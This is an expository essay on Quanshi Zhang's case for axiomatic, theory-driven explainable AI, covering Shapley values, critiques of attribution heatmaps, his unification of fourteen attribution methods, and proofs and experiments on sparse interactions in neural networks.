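# Zhang Quanshi's case for rigorous theoretical foundations in explainable AI

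## Who Zhang Quanshi is and what explanation methods do

Zhang Quanshi, a computer scientist who publishes as Quanshi Zhang, argues that most methods for explaining neural networks are heuristics that researchers adopt because the results look sensible, without a proof of what the methods measure. Zhang thinks explainable AI (XAI), the research that tries to show people why an AI model gives its outputs, should rest on strict definitions, axioms and proofs.

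Zhang is an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he leads the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning. According to the biographical page *Quanshi Zhang*, he earned his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2014 and then was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Song-Chun Zhu, who co-wrote his early papers on interpretable networks.

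### What an explanation of a network looks like

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the label "elephant", through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the training examples. No engineer writes a rule that a trunk counts towards "elephant". Anyone who has the file can read every number in it, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they mean, which is why people call the network a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision*, a 2021 CVPR tutorial, observed that predictions become even harder to understand as researchers make models deeper to improve accuracy.

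In *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang (2019) expressed the difficulty mathematically by describing a deep network as a piecewise linear model. Such a network divides its possible inputs into very many regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This formula is exact, but it is of little use to a doctor who wants to know whether the network found a lesion. Zhang concluded that researchers will never accurately explain 100% of the information in a network.

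Most explanation methods have a more modest aim. As teaching slides from Data Analytics at Texas A&M Lab (2020) describe it, an attribution method takes a trained network and one input, scores how much each feature of the input contributed to the output, and displays the scores as a heatmap, or attribution map. If the network labels a photograph "elephant", the bright areas of the map mark the pixels that supposedly count as evidence for that label.

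Filter visualization is a way to examine the inside of a network. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common design for image recognition, a filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. The grid of its responses is called a feature map. Researchers typically search for or synthesize an image that makes the filter respond as strongly as possible, and the result may resemble fur, a wheel or an eye. This image shows what kind of pattern activates the filter, but not what role that pattern plays in a particular decision.

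### Masking and the Shapley value

A natural way to test whether part of an input matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. Networks usually need a complete input, so researchers mask the part instead, replacing it with an uninformative value called the baseline value. Black or grey pixels are common choices for images. Whether a value is uninformative depends on the data. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, for example, so a blacked-out patch may itself carry information.

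Masking one part at a time also gives misleading results when parts work together. If either of two patches is enough for the network to recognize an elephant, masking one of them changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. The Shapley value addresses this by considering every combination of parts. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it jointly. Zhang (2020) presents the standard application to neural networks in *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science*, with the input parts as the players and the network's output as the payoff.

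Let N be the set of all n input parts, and let v(S) be the output when the network receives only the parts in the set S, with baseline values in place of the rest. The Shapley value of part i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when part i joins the parts in S. The first bracket is a weight: if someone revealed the parts one by one in random order, it is the probability that exactly the parts in S would come before i. In words, the Shapley value is the average change that a part makes to the output when it arrives, taken over all possible orders of arrival.

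Suppose a medical model uses scans of two organs to score the case for surgery. It outputs 0 with both scans masked, 0.2 with scan A alone, 0.1 with scan B alone and 0.9 with both. Scan A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Scan B adds 0.1 or 0.7, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

Zhang's reason for calling such scores "strict" is that they follow from four axioms, or properties that every acceptable measure must have:

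- **Linearity:** if one model's output is always the sum of two other models' outputs, then each part's score is the sum of its scores in those two models.
- **Dummy:** a part that adds the same amount to the output whatever else is present receives exactly that amount.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that have the same effect in every combination receive the same score.
- **Efficiency:** the scores of all the parts add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked input.

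Deriving a measure from axioms means stating the required properties first and then proving which measures satisfy them. Only one measure satisfies the axioms here. In the two-scan example, linearity lets us split the model into three simpler ones: one in which scan A always adds 0.2, one in which scan B always adds 0.1, and one that outputs the remaining 0.6 only when both scans are present. The dummy axiom determines the scores in the first two models. In the third, symmetry requires equal scores and efficiency requires them to total 0.6, so each scan receives 0.3. Adding the scores from the three models gives 0.5 for scan A and 0.4 for scan B, as before, and no other scores satisfy the axioms.

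Someone who prefers different attribution scores must therefore reject one of the axioms or the way the problem was set up, and can no longer just argue that another heatmap looks better. Lundberg and Lee had brought this style of argument to XAI in 2017 with SHAP, a framework that explains predictions with Shapley values. They defined a class of attribution methods that covered six existing ones, proved that only one solution in the class has a set of desirable properties, and pointed out that several recent methods lacked those properties.

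The axioms govern only how to divide the payoff. They do not determine v, which depends on the baseline value, or whether a player should be a pixel, a patch or a whole object. Zhang lists both as remaining issues. The exact calculation is also impractical with many parts because it needs the output for every combination of them. Ten parts require 1,024 masked inputs and twenty require more than a million, so researchers must group pixels into larger parts or estimate the values from a sample.

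### From object parts to mathematical measures

Zhang's early work on interpretability, which had little to do with axioms, was about giving the contents of a trained network meanings that people recognize. On his staff page, John Hopcroft Center's *Quanshi Zhang*, he says the aim was to turn the network's black-box representation into a hierarchical model whose elements have such meanings. For images, those were mostly object parts, such as a horse's head.

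One result was the explanatory graph, which Zhang, Zhu and three co-authors presented in 2018. The method starts from a trained CNN and uses no human labels for parts or textures. A single filter often responds to several unrelated things, such as a head in one image and a branch in another. So the researchers treated the responses in its feature map as a mixture of patterns and separated them statistically, as one might separate overlapping clusters of points. Each pattern becomes a node in the graph. Edges link patterns that tend to appear together in a stable spatial arrangement, with large parts in the upper layers and smaller subparts below. Zhang tested the nodes by using them to locate named object parts, with only about three labelled examples of each part, and reported that localization errors fell by between one third and two thirds.

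The interpretable CNN, also from 2018, built the same idea into training. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Zhang, Ying Nian Wu and Zhu added a second loss for each filter, which rewards high mutual information between the filter's feature map and a set of possible part locations. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. A filter scores well if it responds at one location when its part is present, which pushes it to specialize in the same part across images. Zhang reported that these filters were much more interpretable than ordinary ones, and that the networks were better than traditional CNNs at classifying images into many categories.

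In slides from January 2019, under the heading "Deep learning, a science or a technology?", Zhang called for explanations that go beyond recognizable parts and state what share of a network's information people can interpret. His example was a network with 83% of its information in object parts, 7% in textures and 10% that people could not interpret. He had a method for estimating such shares. A second network, the explainer, reconstructs the first network's features by mixing an interpretable signal with an ordinary one, in proportions p and 1 − p, and training pushes p as high as possible. This is a real attempt at measurement, but the percentage depends on how the researchers define an interpretable signal. A different definition of an object part could produce a different percentage, and the method provides no way to determine which is right.

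The change of direction became explicit in an article in the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin. Its title, *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模(一篇icml)*, translates as "The interpretability of neural networks, from empiricism to mathematical modelling (an ICML paper)". The article introduces a paper that Zhang's team and Microsoft Research Asia presented at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper is about neural networks that process language.

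That paper estimates how much information about each input word a given layer still uses. Zhang argued that amounts of information can be compared fairly across layers and across different networks, while familiar attribution maps, including those based on gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input), do not allow a fair comparison between layers. The team found that BERT and the Transformer, two language models of the time, usually discarded meaningless words in the first third of their layers, while the LSTM, an older design, failed to distinguish the important words. It also found that the CNN and the LSTM mostly relied on runs of consecutive words, while BERT and the Transformer picked out important words individually.

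A related measure from 2020 treats the features of two networks as consistent if the second network's features can be reconstructed from the first's. It grades the consistency by the number of non-linear operations the reconstruction takes, with zero for a purely linear one. Neither measure requires anyone to define object parts, such as a horse's head.

The Shapley value became central in Zhang's slides *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science*, which divided his research into "strict" and "fine-grained" explanations. He classed Shapley values and interactions (the joint effects of several input parts beyond what smaller groups of them produce) as strict, and explanatory graphs and interpretable filters as fine-grained. He had not abandoned the earlier work, but he no longer presented it as the source of rigour. He described the field's progress towards his vision as "still far from science".

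### Where Zhang has made the case

Zhang has mostly argued for this programme at academic events, several of which he helped to organize:

- **16 January 2019.** Zhang gave a talk in an online seminar on explainable AI run by VALSE, a Chinese seminar series on computer vision and machine learning. The programme, VALSE's *20190116-03 可解释性AI专题* (2019), also lists him on a panel with Zhou Bolei, Liu Shixia and Liu Risheng. Among its questions were how to measure interpretability scientifically and whether interpretability is necessary at all.
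- **2019.** The Jiqizhixin article took the case to a wider Chinese readership.
- **7 January, almost certainly 2021.** Zhang presented *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science* at a tutorial of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The page for IJCAI's *Trustworthiness of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) still gives the original date of July 2020, but its schedule has the January date, and Zhang's slides cite papers from a 2021 conference.
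- **23 July 2021.** Zhang (2021), in *Welcome*, opened an ICML workshop on the foundations and criticism of XAI. The organizers of ICML's *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021) named the lack of a theoretical definition of XAI as one of the field's bottlenecks. Their invited speakers included Zhu, Cynthia Rudin and Mukund Sundararajan, whose talk had the title "Analysis Not Explainability".
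- **21 August 2021.** At the next IJCAI, Zhang (2021), in *Theoretically Unifying Conceptual Explanation and Generalization of DNNs*, proposed interactions as a single theory for two subjects that researchers had studied separately: the concepts a network encodes, and its generalization, meaning how well it performs on new data.

Since then the argument has developed mainly through technical papers. Zhang's laboratory published work on interactions at ICML in 2023 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. A 2024 review by Zhou, Ren and colleagues, *Interpretability of Neural Networks Based on Game-theoretic Interactions*, used interactions to compare fourteen attribution methods and returned to the problem of choosing baseline values. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (2025) considers whether interactions can serve as a first-principles explanation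 of a neural network. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists an ongoing project of Zhang's, dated to November 2027, on proving the rigour of symbolic explanations of neural networks.

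## Why Zhang says most explanation methods are not yet science

Zhang makes his criticism most directly in the IJCAI tutorial slides, which divide research on explaining networks into two kinds. Semantic explanation identifies the concepts a model used to reach a prediction, while mathematical explanation covers what a model can do and why. To illustrate semantic explanation, Zhang imagines a model that recommends surgery and an explanation that breaks the model's score down by organ, so that a doctor can compare the breakdown with the scans.

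Zhang's example of mathematical explanation is a car that has run safely for a year, whose owner wants to know whether to expect an accident once a year or once every ten years. The owner has no accident to analyse and can't work out the rate from a list of the objects the car recognized on past trips. The rate depends on how well the car's network will handle situations it has not met. Zhang also counts other questions about whole networks as mathematical explanation, such as why one architecture outperforms another on a given task. He criticizes both kinds of research, for different reasons.

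### Five complaints about semantic explanation

One slide shows an image beside the heatmaps that six methods produced for it, and makes five complaints:

1. Different methods give conflicting results for the same input.
2. Each method is consistent only with itself. There is no "mutuality" between methods, in Zhang's word, that would let one result confirm or correct another.
3. Very few methods have theoretical foundations.
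4. It is difficult to improve a network with the help of the explanations.
5. The field lacks convincing metrics for evaluating an explanation.

Zhang concludes that many semantic explanations are still "heuristic technologies, rather than science". He says "many" rather than "all", and he presents Shapley values in the same slides as a strict alternative. If he is right that methods really conflict, some of them must be wrong, but a lack of foundations or metrics would mean only that nobody can tell which.

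### The sanity-check experiment

The next slide says that many attribution maps "seem like edge detection" and cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it should change when researchers erase that learning. In their first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized its examples and does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

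Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions using gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and sets negative values to zero along the way, failed. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same even after the researchers had randomized the whole network, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the input changes gradually from the baseline to the full image, had mixed results. Its signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so anyone judging by eye could have missed the change.

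A proof by Nie and colleagues helps explain the failure. According to *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a survey Zhang co-wrote, the proof shows that in simplified convolutional networks, guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image and doesn't pick out what mattered to the decision.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the task. It used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so it passed the test, as plain gradients did. The 2018 experiment is therefore good evidence for Zhang's worry about judging heatmaps by their appearance, but weaker evidence about which methods to discard.

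### Does disagreement show that methods are wrong?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which features matter most and in which direction. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial.

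The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Conflict between attribution methods implies error only if there is just one truly faithful attribution, a premise the 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues states openly. Sarpong and Commey (2026) do not accept this premise in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Methods differ in how they define the absence of a feature, which baseline they use and how they move from the baseline to the input, so they compute different quantities, and "it would be strange if they agreed". On this view, a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the two methods are the same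 in these three respects.

A small example from Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, makes the point concrete. Suppose a model computes

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄,

where X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. How much does X₁ contribute? If a method considers X₁ alone and averages over X₂, the positive and negative effects cancel and the answer is zero. If it credits X₁ with everything that would vanish without it, the answer is 3X₁X₂. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Among cases where X₂ is 1, both give 3X₁.

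Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods mask features in the same way, any difference between their scores comes from how they credit interactions. Methods can also disagree because they mask features differently. In the example, X₄ tends to be high when X₃ is high. Some methods replace a masked X₃ with values that typically accompany the observed X₄, so they give X₄ part of the credit for X₃.

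I find this reply convincing against the claim that conflict proves error.

This reply does not help someone who receives a heatmap labelled "importance" without being told which quantity it shows. That person needs the strict definitions Zhang asks for, and the reply also depends on them.

### Foundations, usefulness and evaluation

Zhang's complaint about foundations never applied to every method. In 2017, Mukund Sundararajan, later a speaker at Zhang's ICML workshop, and two co-authors introduced integrated gradients, which they derived from axioms. One of these, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. SHAP appeared the same year with its own axioms. Both methods were well known when Zhang gave the tutorial, and it is fairer to say that very few methods had theoretical foundations than that none did.

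Axioms may also not be enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to define when an explanation of a single prediction gives any information about the model behind it. For complex models such as deep networks, it gives none unless the developer adds an assumption, such as that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs. An auditor may therefore be unable to conclude anything about the model's other decisions, even from a soundly derived score.

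The fourth complaint, about improving networks, has clear counterexamples. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, who asked annotators to mark irrelevant parts of the input and penalized the network during training for being sensitive to them, which steered it away from known misleading clues. Zhang's own slides report a 5% gain in classification accuracy from using only the most effective components of a network's features. Such successes may still be uncommon in practice, since Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues say in *Position* that explanations rarely influence real-world workflows.

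Zhang's complaint about evaluation has held up best. Nobody knows the true contribution of each pixel, so researchers often delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. But the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may make the output fall. Researchers can remove this problem by retraining the network on damaged images, but this takes a lot of computation. The results also depend on the metric. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

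Bastings and colleagues partly solved this problem by inserting artificial clues into text data, confirming that the trained model relied on them, and checking whether attribution methods ranked those words near the top. This gives a known answer to check the methods against, but only for the planted clues.

The 2025 survey concludes that existing theoretical tests can rule out an explanation method but cannot show that it is faithful. For example, a heatmap that ignores the network's weights is not a faithful explanation of the network, but one that responds to them may still be misleading. No one has yet found a generally applicable condition that guarantees faithfulness.

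### Fourteen methods in one formula

Zhang tries to resolve conflicts between methods by rewriting them in a common mathematical form. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023; Zhang is corresponding author) does this for fourteen methods, whereas Lundberg and Lee had covered six.

The derivation starts with a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of simpler terms around a chosen point, here the baseline. Some terms involve a single input part, and their sum is that part's independent effect. Others involve several parts and vanish if any one of them takes its baseline value. These make up the interaction effects. The paper proves that all fourteen methods compute the score of part i as

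aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢ,ⱼ ψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ,S J(S),

where ψ(j) is the independent effect of part j, J(S) is the interaction effect of the set S, and the weights w say how much of each effect goes to part i. The methods differ only in their weights.

The paper's example is a model that recognizes a study room by computing 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. The Shapley value splits that 2 equally. Occlusion, which masks one object at a time and records the fall in the output, gives the full 2 to each object:

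| Object | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 3⅔ | 5 |
| Desk | ⅔ | 2 |
| Lamp | ⅔ | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 9 |

The paper then proposes three principles for a fair division. An independent effect should go entirely to its own part, an interaction effect should go only to the parts involved, and their shares should add up to the full interaction effect. Occlusion breaks the last principle because it assigns an effect of 2 three times. According to the 2025 survey, six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three principles, including the Shapley value, integrated gradients and a version of DeepLIFT called Rescale. The other eight, including Grad-CAM and occlusion, do not.

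This is a substantial answer to the complaint that each method is consistent only with itself. Researchers can now trace a disagreement between two of these methods to particular weights and show that occlusion scores do not add up to the output.

The choice of method still depends on the principles rather than the formula, and those principles come from a view about what attribution is for. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the lamp disappeared should use occlusion, which gives the correct answer of 2.

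Methods that satisfy all three principles can also disagree. If a model outputs x₁²x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, its output is 1, all of it an interaction effect. The Shapley value gives ½ to each input, while integrated gradients gives ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂ because x₁ enters the product twice. Both divisions are complete, and the principles provide no basis for choosing between them.

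Judging a method by different principles can reverse the result. The survey lists DeepLIFT Rescale as satisfying the three principles above but violating the axioms of Lundberg and Lee. The effects also depend on the baseline, as Shapley values do.

This is not the only way to unify the field. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, all approximate the network with a simpler function near the input. In this framework, the methods differ in what counts as "near" and in how they measure the approximation's error. The paper proves that no method is best for every neighbourhood, and recommends choosing a method by how faithfully it matches the model in the neighbourhood the user cares about. Another framework in the 2025 survey covers 26 methods and compares them by how they remove features and summarize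 the results. The difference between two methods that seems essential therefore depends partly on the framework used to compare them.

The journal version of Zhang's paper, *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (2024), acknowledges that the field has no universally accepted criterion for choosing between methods. The survey reviews seven unifying frameworks and recommends Shapley-based methods, partly because the Shapley value fits five of them, but cautions that this fit does not guarantee faithfulness in practice.

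### Why more proofs would not be enough

Zhang also criticizes researchers who study the capacity of networks mathematically. Much of this work consists of proofs about generalization, such as an upper limit on how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data. In his slides, Zhang objects that the analysis holds only under assumptions such as the network being shallow or its layers being infinitely wide. These assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but a theorem about a shallow network cannot explain how recognizable concepts emerge in the deep layers of a real one.

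Zhang's other objection is that "mathematic proof" is not equivalent to "understanding". This would apply even to a theorem about the exact network in the car. An engineer could know a limit on the network's error rate without knowing whether the network recognizes a cyclist by the bicycle or by the lane markings beside it.

The theorists have a reasonable defence. Nie and colleagues also worked with simplified networks, yet their proof helped explain why guided backpropagation produces such convincing pictures. Later analyses extended the result to deeper and more realistic networks. Zhang's own unification also needs a simplification. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which has a sharp corner where a Taylor expansion does not apply, so the paper replaces it with a smooth approximation. Unlike a heatmap, a limit on the error rate at least addresses the question about the car's accidents.

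The objection is easier to understand as a description of what Zhang wants from a theory. His slides call for a proved foundation, explanations of image regions with strict meanings, and measures of what a network can do. He also wants these measures to relate to one another and to guide the design and training of networks. A proved foundation alone would not satisfy him, and by this standard the fourteen-method result is incomplete because it does not show how a network will perform on new data. He proposes connecting the two kinds of explanation through the theory of interactions, which Zhou and colleagues also apply to a network's robustness to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that cause errors.

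## What Zhang proposes as a foundation, and how much of it is proved

In the "Vision for XAI science" in the IJCAI slides, Zhang calls for a proved foundation, strict explanations and metrics for what a network can represent. Interactions are only one of the seven metrics he suggests, alongside others such as generalization and robustness to adversarial attacks. By 2025, Zhang and his co-authors were asking whether interactions could serve as the foundation itself.

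*Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* gives four reasons to think so. Interactions rest on axioms and turn a network's decision into a set of symbolic concepts. They help explain several phenomena at once, including generalization and sensitivity to adversarial attacks. They offer a common account of existing techniques, such as the fourteen attribution methods. They also describe how a network changes during training. Only the first reason concerns whether interactions describe a network's decisions correctly, and the other three are about how useful the theory is. The article was published as a "Personal View" and describes the existence of a first-principles explanation as still an open problem.

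### What an interaction is

An AND interaction is an effect on the output that appears only when every part in a set S is present. Its size is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L),

where the sum runs over every subset L of S, including the empty set and S itself. As before, v(L) is the output when the network receives only the parts in L. The formula takes the output for the whole set and removes whatever smaller subsets already account for. It comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1963.

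Here is an invented example. A network scores how positive a phrase is, and the phrase is "not good".

| Words present | Output | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | −3.0 |

The joint effect is −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = −3.0, and the three effects add up to the output for the full phrase, −1.5. Splitting the joint effect equally between the two words gives Shapley values of −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 for "not" and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "good". The interactions show that "good" is a strong positive word whose effect "not" reverses, whereas its Shapley value makes it look like a weak positive word.

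An OR interaction takes effect when at least one part in its set is left unmasked. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, give the example of a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to signal a negative opinion. AND interactions can express the same relationship, but it takes many more of them. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognize the sky, a single OR interaction can describe this, while AND interactions alone would require 1,023.

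### Why exact matching is not enough

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), Ren, Li and colleagues proved that AND interactions have the property that Zhang's group now calls universal matching. For any masked version of an input, the network's output exactly equals its output on the fully masked input plus the effects of the interactions whose parts are all present. They take this as a guarantee that the interactions encode the same logic as the network.

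That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem holds for any function. An input with ten parts has 1,024 masked versions, and the formula produces one coefficient for each. Interactions computed from random numbers would match those numbers just as well as they match the network's outputs. A table listing the 1,024 outputs would match them too, but it would not count as an explanation. The theorem also covers only masked versions of one input, so it does not predict what the network will do with a different photograph or sentence.

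The theory's substance therefore lies in sparsity, the finding that only a few interactions have a noticeable effect. Random numbers would not produce this pattern. Ren, Li and colleagues observed sparsity but did not prove it, reporting that 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate most of the networks they tried.

### How many interactions networks use

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) report the newest measurements in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category. They also tested language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi families on 100 sentences, and PointNet, a network that recognizes objects from sets of 3D points, on 100 motorbikes. They used ten parts of each photograph or sentence and nine parts of each motorbike.

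The researchers used both AND and OR interactions, which gives 2,048 possible effects for an input with ten parts. They treated an effect as salient if it exceeded 2% of the average difference between the output on a full input and on a fully masked one. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. Larger models did not have noticeably more or fewer of them than smaller ones.

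The researchers then kept only the 100 strongest interactions, added a constant, and predicted the output on every masked version of each input. The predictions had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. This result is much more informative than exact matching because it used about 100 numbers instead of 1,024.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the same interactions recur across inputs. They used a network trained to detect eyeglasses and 50 faces from the CelebA collection. They divided each face into nine labelled parts, such as the nose and the left eye. A dictionary of the 100 most common salient interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average face. For motorbikes from ShapeNet, the figure was 68.7%. Nine parts allow about a thousand possible interactions, so a random dictionary of this size would cover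 about a tenth. But the researchers describe no separate set of test inputs, and a dictionary will fit the inputs it came from better than new ones. The comparison also relies on people having labelled corresponding parts in every face.

Another experiment is relevant to Zhang's demand for metrics. The researchers trained two copies of an image network on different halves of a dataset, and counted an interaction as generalizable if both copies used it on the same image with the same sign. More than 70% of the effect of single parts was generalizable, but only about a third of the effect of six-part interactions. During training, the network first strengthened simple interactions and weakened complex ones. The complex interactions grew again as the network began to overfit, learning details of its training images that do not help with new images. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic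 Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof of this two-phase pattern.

The theory comes closest to joining Zhang's two kinds of explanation here, because the same quantities describe both a single decision and the network's ability to generalize. It still cannot be used to predict how often the car in Zhang's example will have an accident.

### What the proofs establish

The first attempt to prove sparsity was *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, by Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023). Their proof covers AND interactions and needs three conditions:

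- Interactions above a certain order have no effect.
- On average, the output does not fall as more parts of the input become visible.
- On average, the output does not collapse when parts are masked. If half the parts are visible, for example, the average output must be at least (½)^p of its value on the full input, where p is a fixed positive number.

Under these conditions, an upper limit on the number of salient interactions can be derived. This limit is usually far below the number of possible interactions, unless positive and negative effects almost cancel out.

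They compared the limit with three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each, which gives 1,024 possible interactions per sentence. The models averaged about 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence, while the limit averaged 184 to 293. The second condition held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model. The remaining sentences averaged more salient interactions, about 43 to 80, but these were still a small minority of those possible. Since sparsity also appears where one of the conditions fails, the conditions cannot be the whole reason for it.

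Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases in which interactions are not sparse. One is a network that reports whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, where changing any digit reverses the answer. Another is a network with random noise in its output, because the formula for a large set adds up many outputs and their noise accumulates. The researchers conclude that sparsity comes from the kind of task a network performs, not from its architecture.

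The 2026 proof drops the limit on order and has two criteria. Both concern v̄(k), the average output over all masked versions of an input in which exactly k parts are visible. Monotonicity requires v̄(k) to rise as k increases. Smoothness requires that

|v̄(k + 2) − 2v̄(k + 1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n,

where n is the number of parts and C is a constant. In words, the average benefit of revealing one more part may change only gradually. The number of salient interactions then has the upper bound

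U = M / (ηε).

ε is the tolerance above which an effect counts as salient. To find M, the researchers add up the effects of all interactions of the same order, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. M is the smallest total absolute value these sums can have while reproducing the averages v̄(k) to within ε. The cancellation factor η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the total strength that remains after cancellation, so dividing M by η gives the total strength of all the interactions. Each salient interaction contributes at least ε to that total, so there are at most M/(ηε) of them.

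The result depends heavily on η. In an invented example where M is 2 and ε is 0.02, the bound is 250 interactions if η is 0.4, but 1,000 if η is 0.1. A bound of 1,000 is a weak limit for an input with 2,048 possible interactions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured η rather than deriving it. For language models it averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 on about 97% of inputs; for image classifiers it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 on about 87%. Computing η also requires the strengths of all the interactions, and anyone who has those can count the salient ones directly. The bound therefore explains why few interactions are salient when there is little cancelling, but it cannot predict their number in advance.

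For each combination of n, C and ε, the researchers sampled 10,000 sequences of averages that satisfy the two criteria, and reported as M the value that 95% of them stay below. M is therefore not a guaranteed maximum either. They chose values of C in line with those of real networks, but the sequences that trained networks produce may not resemble a uniform sample.

The two criteria, together with limited cancellation, cap the number of salient interactions. This description is more accurate than the one in the 2026 paper's abstract, where the criteria "lead to the emergence" of sparse interactions. The evidence that networks meet these conditions and that their interactions are sparse comes from experiments.

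### Does the method produce the sparsity it finds?

With both AND and OR interactions allowed, an input with ten parts has 2,048 coefficients but only 1,024 outputs to match, so many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues choose the set with the smallest total strength that matches every output to within ε. This resembles LASSO, a statistical technique that pushes unimportant coefficients to zero. A sceptic could say that they found sparsity because their method selects for it.

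They reply that the procedure encourages sparsity, but that experiments must determine whether the result is truly sparse. This answer is reasonable, because no fitting procedure could compress 1,024 random numbers into 100 coefficients and still achieve an R² of 0.997. The 2023 counts also support this answer, because the formula for AND interactions fixes every coefficient once the outputs are known. But the exact counts depend on the threshold researchers choose. In 2023, an interaction in a language model counted as salient if it had at least 5% of the strength of the strongest one, so a single very strong interaction could make many others look negligible.

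The small number of parts is a more serious limitation. For photographs, the researchers divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks and selected the ten with the strongest average response. For text, they chose meaningful words and phrases by hand. They never masked the rest of the input, so the results describe how a network combines ten selected parts while everything else stays visible.

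The reason is again the amount of computation needed to mask every combination, which for 25 blocks would mean more than 33 million outputs per photograph. To check their criteria on the whole grid, the researchers merged the blocks into 13 parts. The mathematics applies to inputs with more parts, where sparsity would be most useful, but the direct evidence comes from inputs with about ten.

### Baseline values and the division of the input

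Interactions have the same two unsolved problems as Shapley values: how to choose baseline values and how to divide the input into parts. In the "not good" example, suppose a different placeholder for "good" changes the output for "not" alone from −0.5 to −1. The joint effect then shrinks from −3.0 to −2.5, even though the network is the same.

Ren, Li and colleagues state that sparsity depends partly on the baseline values, and call the best choice an open problem. They start from the average value of each input part and adjust it within a narrow range until the interactions become as sparse as possible. The adjustment preserves exact matching, so it does not reduce accuracy. However, the baseline that gives the shortest explanation may not best represent a missing word or patch.

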